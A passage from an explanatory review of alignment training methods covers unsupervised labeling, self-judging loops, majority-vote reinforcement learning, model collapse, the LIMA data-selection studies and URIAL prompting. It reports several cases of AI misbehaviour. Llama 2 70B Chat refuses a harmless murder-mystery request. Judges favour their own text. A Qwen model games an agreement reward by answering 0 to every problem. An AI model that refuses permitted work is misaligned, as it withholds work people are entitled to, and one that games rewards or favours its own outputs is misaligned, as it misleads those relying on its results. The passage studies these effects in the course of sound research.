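On the gender task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so their labels could not have taught the model its ability. ICM's win over human labels on assistant answers is less impressive because those labels were noisy. Each training example was labeled by one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people.

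In a larger test, the researchers used ICM with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus rated this assistant about as highly as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. The assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. These comparisons rely on the scores of another reward model rather than the judgments of human readers.

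*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a possible explanation for ICM's success. When a pretrained model assigns a set of labels high joint probability, the set has a short description given what the model has already learned. Preferring such labels protects against overfitting, much as preferring simple explanations does. The paper describes the full pipeline as semi-supervised because the method draws on all the human-written text in the pretraining data.

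This also explains how ICM fails. Wen and colleagues made a set of poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as "better", and ICM did no better than guessing. The pretraining data doesn't contain this private taste as a standard for poetry, so searching for coherence can't find it.

A more worrying failure occurs when the model finds a coherent idea other than the intended one. Nobody would notice this without correct labels to compare against. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a note to GSM8K problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements'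 political leaning better than their accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive method instead of ICM. It starts with the model's own guesses and repeatedly uses them as examples in the prompt. They report, citing Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues' *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's. ICM might resist these cues better, but its objective does not favor truth over another idea the model finds equally coherent.

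A few well-chosen human labels can help. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to predict how people from different countries would answer survey questions. For the three groups it predicted worst, people supplied answers to the four questions on which the model was least certain. Accuracy improved substantially for all three groups, with the largest gain (33%) for Nigeria.

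### When does judging help?

A judge can improve a model only if it can recognize good answers more reliably than the model produces them. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p and writes two answers, and the judge picks the correct one with probability a whenever exactly one is correct. The chosen answer is then correct with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

If p is 0.5 and a is 0.92, choosing raises accuracy from 50% to 71%. If a is 0.54, accuracy rises only to 52%. These values of a are close to the accuracy of ALMA's judge on RewardBench, which was 92% on ordinary chat and on reasoning but 54%, barely better than chance, on the harder chat comparisons. The judge's overall accuracy of 86% is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop will help on difficult requests.

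If a falls below 0.5, choosing makes the model worse. This can easily happen when the same model writes and judges. A model that has learned the wrong capital city will tend to give that answer and then approve it. It can check an equation more reliably, by substituting its solution and comparing the two sides. Yuan and colleagues' results partly fit this, since two rounds of whole-answer judging did not improve factual recall. But arithmetic got worse, which shows that a checkable task isn't enough if the judge doesn't check the answer.

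Judges also prefer some features of an answer that have little to do with its quality, such as length, and a loop can make this preference much more harmful. If a judge chooses long answers slightly more often, the next model will write longer answers, and the judge will again prefer the longest of those. The model's answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment grew to 2.3 times their original length in two rounds, as one would expect from this process.

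Models can also be biased toward their own writing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and an early version of Claude favored itself by about 25%, although the researchers had too little data to be sure of the cause. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognizing their own text, and found that the better a model was at this, the more it favored that text. In a self-rewarding loop, where the same model writes every candidate, the bias may favor the candidates most typical of that model, which would make its answers more uniform over time.

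### Rewards from agreement

Some methods reward a model for agreeing with itself instead of using a judge's score. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers a problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward. TTRL needs no reference answers, unlike reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It can work because the most common answer is often right.

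A small example shows both the attraction and the danger. Imagine a problem with two possible answers, and suppose each round of training makes the model right as often as a majority of three attempts would be:

new p = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Training a model on its own judgments makes it more certain of whatever it already preferred. In a simplified case with two possible answers, the one the model gives 60% of the time rises to 65%, 72% and then 80%, while the other falls from 40% to 35%, 28% and then 20%. Real training follows a more complicated path, but *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that rewards for agreement and rewards for confidence both push a model in this direction.

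In the experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such reward. Adjusting the training settings did not prevent the fall, and its timing depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy. Training on a small set of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong.

Other researchers have observed the same breakdown. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward for agreement jumped at about the time accuracy on unseen problems collapsed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training on majority answers with training on correct ones, using Qwen2.5-7B and problems from the AIME competition. Agreement among the model's attempts rose much faster with majority answers, but accuracy did not rise with it.

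*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 training steps on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel. It had reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and a formula for the wheel's speed, but then replaced them with 0. All the attempts earned the full reward because they all ended in 0.

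A wrong majority vote on one problem need not do much damage. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in the reward across whole batches of problems have something in common. If they don't, they should largely cancel out, like the scattered mistakes in Self-Instruct's data. The constant answer of 0 is so harmful because it is the same error on every problem.

Several fixes make it harder for a model's answers to agree for reasons other than being correct. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes votes on a rephrased version of each question. Its majority answers stayed about as accurate throughout training, while those from plain majority voting became much less accurate. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies a bonus for rare answers in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts and divides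 the difference by the spread of the rewards. A fixed bonus prevented collapse if it was added to the reward before this division, but not if it was added afterwards. The division rescales the reward as attempts become more alike, but it doesn't rescale a bonus added later.

In He and colleagues' tests, the model kept improving without this collapse when it used self-verification, checking each answer against the problem. They describe the evidence as preliminary. Self-verification meets the condition for a useful judge because the problem provides information that agreement between attempts does not.

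### Does training on model text destroy variety?

Researchers also use "model collapse" for a different problem, which can arise even when no reward is involved. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive or distorted text.

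Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples, each on a different subject, and copies their frequencies perfectly. If it writes 1,000 new examples, the probability that a given subject never comes up is (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so on average only about 632 subjects remain. The next model, trained on those new examples, can't write about the missing subjects and loses more in the same way.

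| Rounds of training only on the previous model's text | Subjects left, approximately |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 632 |
| 2 | 469 |
| 5 | 268 |
| 10 | 158 |

Each model in this example matches its training data as closely as possible, yet five-sixths of the variety is gone after ten rounds. A judge that prefers typical answers would speed up the loss.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the damage comes from discarding the earlier data. In practice, new model text is added to existing human text. If the 1,000 original examples stay in the training set, no subject can disappear, even after ten rounds, when the originals make up only one-eleventh of the data. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-round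 value if the datasets accumulate. They saw the same contrast in experiments with models of language, images and molecules. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

The reply is convincing about variety, and successful self-training methods have tended to follow it. Li and colleagues used human text for every answer and kept their seeds in each round. ALMA kept its seeds and all its earlier data, and trained from the base model each time. Yuan and colleagues trained each new model from the previous one, using only new pairs, but they stopped after two such rounds, which is too few to show whether variety would suffer.

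Keeping old data in the training set does not correct a judge's mistakes, however. Yasunaga and colleagues still had the seed examples in theirs, but when they sampled answers only from their latest model, they saw more invented facts and slightly worse answers on scientific subjects. They got better results when they continued to draw two-thirds of the answers from models that had never trained on self-judged data.

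## Are a thousand good examples enough?

In ALMA, tuning on the seed examples gave most of the improvement, and ten rounds of self-training added little. A developer might therefore skip the self-training and put the effort into a small set of examples. Researchers at Meta and three universities tried this in 2023 with LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"). They tuned a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and on 43% of test prompts people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's. Later studies agree that a few thousand examples can improve a model substantially, but disagree about which examples to choose. Many elaborate selection methods do no better than picking at random.

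### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues started from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. They wanted prompts that varied widely and answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens | Share of all response text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
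| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Stories from Reddit | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The paper's introduction gives the number of hand-written examples as 250, but this breakdown shows 200. The researchers took the other 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, one from each of 50 tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing, and made only slight edits to some of them.

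The researchers selected examples differently for each source. They sampled Stack Exchange's communities so that the largest, such as programming, would not dominate. Within each community, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone and kept the top answer if it passed filters for score, length and style. For wikiHow, they picked a category and then an article, using the title as the prompt and the article as the response. They chose the Reddit stories by hand because jokes on Reddit often get more votes than helpful answers. Many of the answers they wrote themselves begin by acknowledging the question, which seemed to help in early tests.

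A thousand examples can contain a lot of text. The set has about 750,000 tokens, and its average response is nearly 700 tokens long. In InstructGPT's data, the median response to a contractor's prompt was 18 tokens long.

Training ran for 15 passes through the data, with 32 examples per update, or about 31 updates per pass. The model's prediction error on held-out text poorly predicted the quality of its answers, so the researchers read its answers to 50 extra prompts and picked a version from between the 5th and 10th passes. That version had received roughly 160 to 310 updates, with no preference training or reinforcement learning.

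### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats in its pretraining text to use when it answers people. A base model can continue a text as an exam, a forum argument or an expert's patient explanation. If the hypothesis is right, tuning mainly gets the model to write like the expert every time.

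If alignment is largely about style, as the hypothesis holds, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. The experiment tests this corollary, so it bears on the hypothesis only indirectly. If small sets failed, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis, but their success wouldn't prove it, because the examples might have taught the model something new that happens to be quick to learn.

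### How LIMA compared with other assistants

The test had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 that a second group of the researchers wrote. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. The versions of GPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's assistant) date from April 2023.

| Opponent | LIMA better, or neither clearly better | Opponent better |
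|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |

The middle column combines wins and ties, which makes LIMA look stronger than it was. Against Claude, LIMA won 24% of the comparisons, tied 22% and lost 54%, so its win rate is 35% if a tie counts as half a win. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. LIMA was clearly weaker than the best assistants of its day, but closer than one might expect from so little tuning.

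A fifth opponent, Alpaca 65B, is the fairest comparison because it had the same base model as LIMA. People tended to prefer LIMA's answers, although Alpaca had trained on 52 times as many examples. LIMA's win over text-davinci-003 is harder to interpret because the two models had different bases. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback, but LIMA's advantage may come from LLaMA, so the win doesn't show that preference training is unnecessary.

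The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 50% excellent and 38% acceptable, and 12% failed to meet the prompt's requirements. Of the 50 prompts, 43 resembled some training example in format. The researchers added 13 more unfamiliar prompts to the other seven. Of LIMA's answers to these 20 prompts, 9 were excellent, 7 were acceptable and 4 failed. The failure rate is higher, at 20%, but four failures are too few to show whether unfamiliar formats caused more trouble.

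Every example in LIMA's training data was a single question with a single answer. In ten live chats, the model still referred back to earlier turns, but in six of them it failed to follow the user within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted 20 more from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%.

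This is the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so LLaMA had probably learned most of that from its pretraining text. The test was small, though, and the people who built the model also graded it.

### Variety, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues then tested which features of the data mattered, using a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. For each training set, they sampled five answers to every test prompt and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. They used at least 2,000 examples each time because training a model of this size on 1,000 was less stable. These tests therefore don't directly show whether 1,000 is enough.

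To test variety, they compared 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The researchers acknowledge that the two sources differ in other ways. The table above shows that wikiHow's answers are more than three times as long. To test quality, they removed the filters from the Stack Exchange data, and the score dropped by half a point. To test quantity, they made the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16 times larger, and the score did not improve.

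The result on quantity has had the most influence, but it comes from a test with one data source and one judge. All the added examples were Stack Exchange answers, so the test shows that more of the same kind adds little. New kinds of tasks might have added more. The judge, ChatGPT, graded helpfulness and might have missed an improvement in accuracy. In contrast, when Li and colleagues trained on the top-rated pairs from instruction backtranslation, their model's win rate kept rising as they added data.

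### Objections to the experiment

LIMA's first evaluation included no standard benchmarks. This is a serious gap because the hypothesis is about knowledge and capabilities, which a preference test measures poorly. Gudibande and colleagues found, with imitations of ChatGPT, that a confident style can mislead crowd workers. Benchmarks have their own faults, and human preference is closer to what users of an assistant care about, which is a reason to report both.

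The test prompts may also have favoured LIMA. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, and Zhou and colleagues admit "significant contact between the groups" beforehand. The other assistants had no such link to the test. The objection is sound in principle, but later results on other prompts suggest that this link explains little of LIMA's success.

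Another objection is that developers use preference training to make a model safe and consistent, so a test of which answers people prefer doesn't measure what that training is for. This is only partly right, since InstructGPT's preference training put helpfulness first, and LIMA's test measured helpfulness. The concern about consistency is fairer, because the LIMA paper concedes that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak answer. LIMA also gave unsafe answers to some of the malicious prompts it was tested on.

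The hypothesis is also too loose to test properly. It doesn't define "capability" or specify how much "almost entirely" leaves out, and its corollary doesn't specify what performance would be sufficient. As a result, neither LIMA's losses to GPT-4 nor its wins over Alpaca can settle whether the hypothesis is true.

### The same examples on benchmarks

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing benchmarks. They tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's data. For comparison, they also tuned MPT-7B on a set of 59,300 examples and MPT-30B on a set of 56,200. Both sets contain more short factual questions and traditional language tasks than LIMA's. They scored the models on 34 benchmarks and had GPT-4 compare how they answered LIMA's 300 test prompts.

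On the benchmarks, LIMA's data improved both base models, but the larger sets improved them more. Their size was not the reason, since MPT-7B reached the same average score with 5,000 random examples from its larger set as with the whole set, and 1,000 random examples were enough for MPT-30B.

By contrast, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-tuned MPT-30B to the model trained on all 56,200 examples 60.7% of the time, and to the one trained on the random 1,000 examples 79.5% of the time, with ties excluded. A model trained on a thousand examples could therefore do well on either kind of test, depending on which examples were used.

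Combining the two kinds of data worked for both. MPT-7B tuned on LIMA's examples plus the random 5,000 scored close to the model tuned on the full set on the benchmarks, and GPT-4 preferred it to the model tuned on LIMA's data alone 65.1% of the time. For MPT-30B, with 1,000 examples added to LIMA's, GPT-4 preferred the combined version 46.7% of the time.

Jha and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge answers to 300 prompts from the larger instruction set's own test data, and it still preferred the LIMA-tuned models. LIMA's success therefore can't depend entirely on test prompts that resemble its training prompts. GPT-4 may have preferred these models partly because they wrote longer answers with more bullet points, but the researchers did not check how much this influenced its judgments. They also trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

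### What makes an example good?

LIMA chose its examples using votes, filters and its researchers' own judgment. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 examples in Alpaca's data from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaMA models tuned on these examples beat models tuned on the full set or on a random 9,000. Three people also compared answers from the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts. The model tuned on the filtered data won on 63, the model tuned on the full data won on 33, and they tied on 64.

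After Chen and colleagues had filtered out the bad examples, cutting the set further made the models worse. Models trained on a random 3,000 or 6,000 of the 9,229 selected examples did worse than those trained on all of them, and it took about 6,000 to match the full Alpaca set. LIMA's scores had levelled off at 2,000 examples, but Alpaca's answers are much shorter, so each one gives the model less to learn from. Filtering also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, from 40.9 with the full set to 38.8. The model trained on filtered data scored higher on three other benchmarks, but by less than a point.

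*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used a much simpler selection rule, tuning Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. In comparisons on 1,030 prompts from five test sets, GPT-4 preferred this model 46.3% of the time and one tuned on LIMA's data 28.3% of the time, with the rest ties. The model also beat versions tuned on the full Alpaca set and on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT rated highest. ChatGPT had given most of the longest examples a score of only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have excluded them.

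Judges tend to favour long answers, which could explain the whole result. Zhao and colleagues checked for this bias in several ways. The LIMA model lost to theirs even though its answers were about as long. When they forced the Alpaca models to write longer answers, GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. They also asked people to compare answers while ignoring length, and 71% of the 425 judgments favoured their model over the one trained on all of Alpaca. Length bias is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

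The advantage did not hold for every base model, however. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were as follows.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.7% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 that ChatGPT rated highest | 2.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| LIMA's 1,000 | 2.7% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 longest | 3.2% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.0% | 11.7% | 8.4% |

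LIMA's data did better than the longest examples on the 13-billion-parameter model, and the gaps between the selection methods are mostly small. Rewriting the answers made a much larger difference. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise each of the 1,000 responses and write a better one. This rewriting, which is a form of distillation rather than selection, nearly doubled the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama, although the model's answers stayed about the same length.

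Length is probably a useful sign of quality in Alpaca because so many of its responses are short, and a long one is more likely to explain something. But longer responses aren't always better. LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as those in the Alpaca selection, yet the model trained on them usually lost to the one trained on the Alpaca selection.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a thousand examples can raise benchmark scores. On tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, Llama 2 7B averaged 53.1% before tuning and 55.9% after training on LIMA's data, while training on the full Alpaca set barely changed the average. They suggest that some data is better at teaching a model to work through a task using knowledge it already has. They left out two common tests, HellaSwag because it shares examples with LIMA's training set, and GSM8K because none of the models could do the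 mathematics.

### Chosen examples against random ones

A method for choosing data has to beat a random sample of the same size, or the effort is wasted. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, put four methods to this test on LLaMA 7B, with four instruction datasets and samples of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Two of the methods were ChatGPT's scores and response length. A third, called Cherry, ranks each example by

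loss(response, given the instruction) / loss(response on its own)

A ratio near 1 means that reading the instruction hardly helps the model predict the response. Cherry keeps the examples with the highest ratios because the model has the most to learn from them. The fourth method, DEITA, trains a small scorer to rate quality and then skips any example that is too similar to one it has already selected.

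Only DEITA consistently beat random samples on AlpacaEval. Cherry was the best method for picking 5,000 examples from one dataset but the worst for picking 10,000 from it. Diddee and Ippolito corrected the win rates for length, which may be why choosing the longest examples did worse than in the earlier study. DEITA was the only one of the four methods that rejected near-duplicates in its final selection, so its success fits LIMA's finding about variety.

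Selecting a subset of examples can also cost more than it saves in training. For Alpaca's data, training on all 52,000 examples cost $15.60. Scoring them cost $12.66 with ChatGPT, $33.80 with DEITA and $111.15 with Cherry.

However, when Diddee and Ippolito drew random samples only from examples that none of the methods had picked, the resulting models did worse in most tests. The methods evidently find examples of some value, but an ordinary random sample includes enough of these to do nearly as well.

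Papers that introduce a new selection method tend to report clearer gains. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), random subsets of 1% to 15% of the Alpaca data always produced worse models than the full set, while the paper's own selections produced better ones. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that selections of 10% beat the full data in nearly every test, but the best competing method varied by benchmark. *LASER* (2025) describes earlier selection results as often brittle. Its method beat the alternatives in almost all settings but gave no significant gain when most of the available data came from two of the seven categories.

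Selection might work better when the developer knows what the model is for. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, studied methods that choose training examples similar to a few samples of the target task. The most reliable measure of similarity compared the changes that two examples would make to the model's weights. Targeted selection usually beat random samples at 500 or 1,000 examples. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew to 10,000, and random samples often matched or beat popular methods. The ranking of the methods also changed with a different pool of data.

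They offer a mathematical reason for the shrinking advantage. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove an upper limit on how much the best selection can gain over a random sample of B examples. The part of the limit that depends most on B is proportional to

B^(−1/d)

where d is the number of dimensions in which the method describes each example. This falls as B grows, but extremely slowly when d is large. With d = 8,192, the value in their plot, going from 500 examples to 10,000 reduces it by less than 0.04%. The measured advantage shrank far more than that, so the theorem gets the direction right but doesn't explain the size of the effect.

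### Larger pools and broader tasks

Most of these studies chose from pools of at most 200,000 examples. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose from 5.8 million, which they collected from the sources of an open dataset, TÜLU 2, without its usual trimming. Their preferred method, RDS+, runs each example through the base model, averages the model's internal activations, and picks the examples whose averages are closest to those of sample questions from the target tasks.

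The table shows average scores for Llama 2 7B on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, code and chat. For the first two columns, the researchers chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each test and trained a separate model on it. The last column shows the average for a single model across all seven tests.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
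| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Cherry's ratio | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| TÜLU 2's human-curated mixture | – | – | 49.5 |

Two of the methods did much worse than random selection, while RDS+ beat it by 4 points with the small pool and by 9 with the large one. This helps reconcile the studies. A large, untidy pool contains many examples that are irrelevant to a given task, so most of a random sample is unhelpful and a good method can improve on it more. Careful selection adds little when the pool already suits the task. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports the same pattern, with only a small improvement over random selection when the pool and the target came from the same dataset. The RDS+ result still calls for some caution, because Ivison and colleagues tuned this variant themselves and guided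 it with sample questions from the tests' own distribution.

Their results also show that what counts as a good example depends heavily on the test. When trained on 326,000 examples selected by Cherry's ratio, the model scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, higher than with RDS+ or the human-curated mixture, but only 17.0 on a reading test, compared with 87.9 for random selection. In a later experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used RDS+ to select examples similar to a set of difficult chat prompts. The model improved on AlpacaEval, but its average over the seven tests was 67.3, compared with 74.7 for random selection.

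A model seems to need more examples as its range of tasks grows. Seven specialised models, each tuned on 10,000 examples selected with RDS+ for one test, averaged 50.5. A single model tuned for all seven tests required 326,000 examples to reach 50.9, and Ivison and colleagues found further gains when they selected more than a million.

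## Can a base model act as an assistant with no training at all?

LIMA used 1,000 training examples, but a base model can act as a passable assistant without training on any. In 2023, Lin and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompts of three base models, and two of the models scored slightly higher than the tuned versions their developers had released. In tests on newer models, the prompted base models fell well behind the tuned ones, especially after the first question in a conversation.

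### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues began by measuring where alignment changes what a model writes. They gave a question q to an aligned model (one with instruction tuning, preference training or both) and had it answer by always choosing its most probable token. This produced an answer o₁, o₂ and so on. At each position t, they gave the base model the question and the aligned model's answer up to that point. They then looked up how the base model ranked the token that the aligned model had chosen next:

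η = rank of oₜ in P_base( next token | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁ )

A position is unshifted if η is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the aligned model answers "Sure! The capital is Paris." The comparison might look like this, with invented ranks.

| Token | Sure | ! | The | capital | is | Paris | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
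| Rank in the base model | 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position | Shifted | Marginal | Unshifted | Unshifted | Unshifted | Unshifted | Unshifted |

Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral Instruct. Across 1,000 real prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% of the aligned model's tokens were among the base model's top three. The researchers report that 5–7% of positions were shifted for these pairs, although the 92.2% figure leaves nearly 8% of tokens outside the top three.

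The tokens that shifted most often were words like "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", which open an answer, link its parts or introduce a closing reminder. Words of refusal and apology, such as "cannot" and "sorry", also shifted often. Tokens for names and facts mostly did not shift. The two models agreed more as the answer went on, and by the end the base model gave the aligned model's token a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches the style of an assistant and that the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model.

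### What the count leaves out

The evidence is good for simple facts, since a base model that ranks "Paris" first had the fact before any tuning. But counting tokens gives each one equal weight, and some matter far more than others. If an aligned model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "I cannot" and the base model would have begun with "Here are", that one difference determines the rest of the answer. Refusals can depend on their first few tokens, which also affects how robust safety training is.

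The base model also had an easier task than writing an answer, because at every position it predicted the next token of an answer the aligned model had already begun. When it disagreed at one position, its next prediction followed the aligned model's token instead of its own. Without this help, a base model with an independent 77.7% chance of agreeing at each position would reproduce the first ten tokens of the aligned answer only 0.777¹⁰, or about 8%, of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the models disagree most near the start. The help matters most for problems that take several steps, because once the aligned model has picked the right method, the base model may find the remaining steps easy to predict, even if it would have picked the wrong method itself.

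Hewitt and colleagues make a related objection, that a small number of changes is not necessarily simple to make. In their chess analogy, a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet knowing which 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

Later work has repeated the rank test on models trained to reason. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised training on reasoning data left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, almost the same as in Lin and colleagues' chat models. Reinforcement learning changed even less. These models had trained on mathematics and procedural reasoning rather than on polite conversation, so we can't tell from a low count of shifted tokens whether training changed a model's conversational style or how it solves problems.

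*Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes a better test than counting the tokens that differ between a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning. It inserts a few of the trained model's token choices into the base model's text, and vice versa, then measures how the swaps affect accuracy.

The rank test can also exaggerate the differences. In an answer about the creators of Superman, the aligned model followed "two American comic book" with "artists" (48%) rather than "writers" (45%). The base model ranked "artists" third, so the position counts as marginal, though either word would have been fine. The aligned model's prompt in that example also included a long paragraph on safety and honesty, while the base model's contained only the question in a simple frame. Some of the shifted words may therefore come from the prompt and not from training.

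### URIAL: rules and three examples

If base and aligned models differ mainly in style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might be enough. URIAL is such a prompt, 671 words (1,011 tokens) long and the same for every question. Its opening rules, which Lin and colleagues adapted from Meta's prompt for Llama 2 Chat, describe a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Three example questions with answers follow, and the user's question comes last.

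The example questions are how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. The first answer is a refusal that expresses sympathy and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. The other two open with a greeting, give a numbered list with a heading and details for each point, and end with an invitation to ask more questions. Lin and colleagues chose this format because ChatGPT and similar models often use it, presumably as a result of human feedback. URIAL therefore benefits a little from that feedback, although it requires no new labels.

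The researchers tested the prompt on 800 ordinary requests and 200 meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200 for safety.

| Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, examples in a plain style | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
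| Llama 2 7B, examples similar to each question | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

For the third row, software searched 800,000 examples for those closest to each question. Three fixed examples in the right style did better. A different set of three gave Mistral almost the same average, 4.64, so the result did not depend on one particular set. With eight examples, the smaller Llama became safer but scored lower on everything else.

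People saw little difference between prompting and tuning. In 100 comparisons, they preferred Mistral prompted with URIAL 20.0% of the time and Mistral Instruct 8.9% of the time, and called 71.1% ties. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 16.5% for URIAL, 8.4% for the tuned model and 75.1% for ties.

One of the paper's own examples is a reason to be careful with GPT-4's scores. A user asked for a great murder mystery twist that avoided old tropes. Llama 2 70B Chat refused on the grounds that murder mysteries could cause harm. The base model with URIAL produced ten twists, and GPT-4 gave the answer full marks on all five qualities, including depth. But five of the ten were the same sentence with a different ending: the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. The answer was certainly better than a refusal, but its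 neat format seems to have led GPT-4 to overrate its thin content.

Lin and colleagues note that the open models were weak at code and mathematics with or without URIAL, and that such tasks may still require tuning.

### Newer models and second questions

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt on more base models. They used MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of Lin and colleagues' test questions. In the table, "tuned" means the developer's assistant version of the model.

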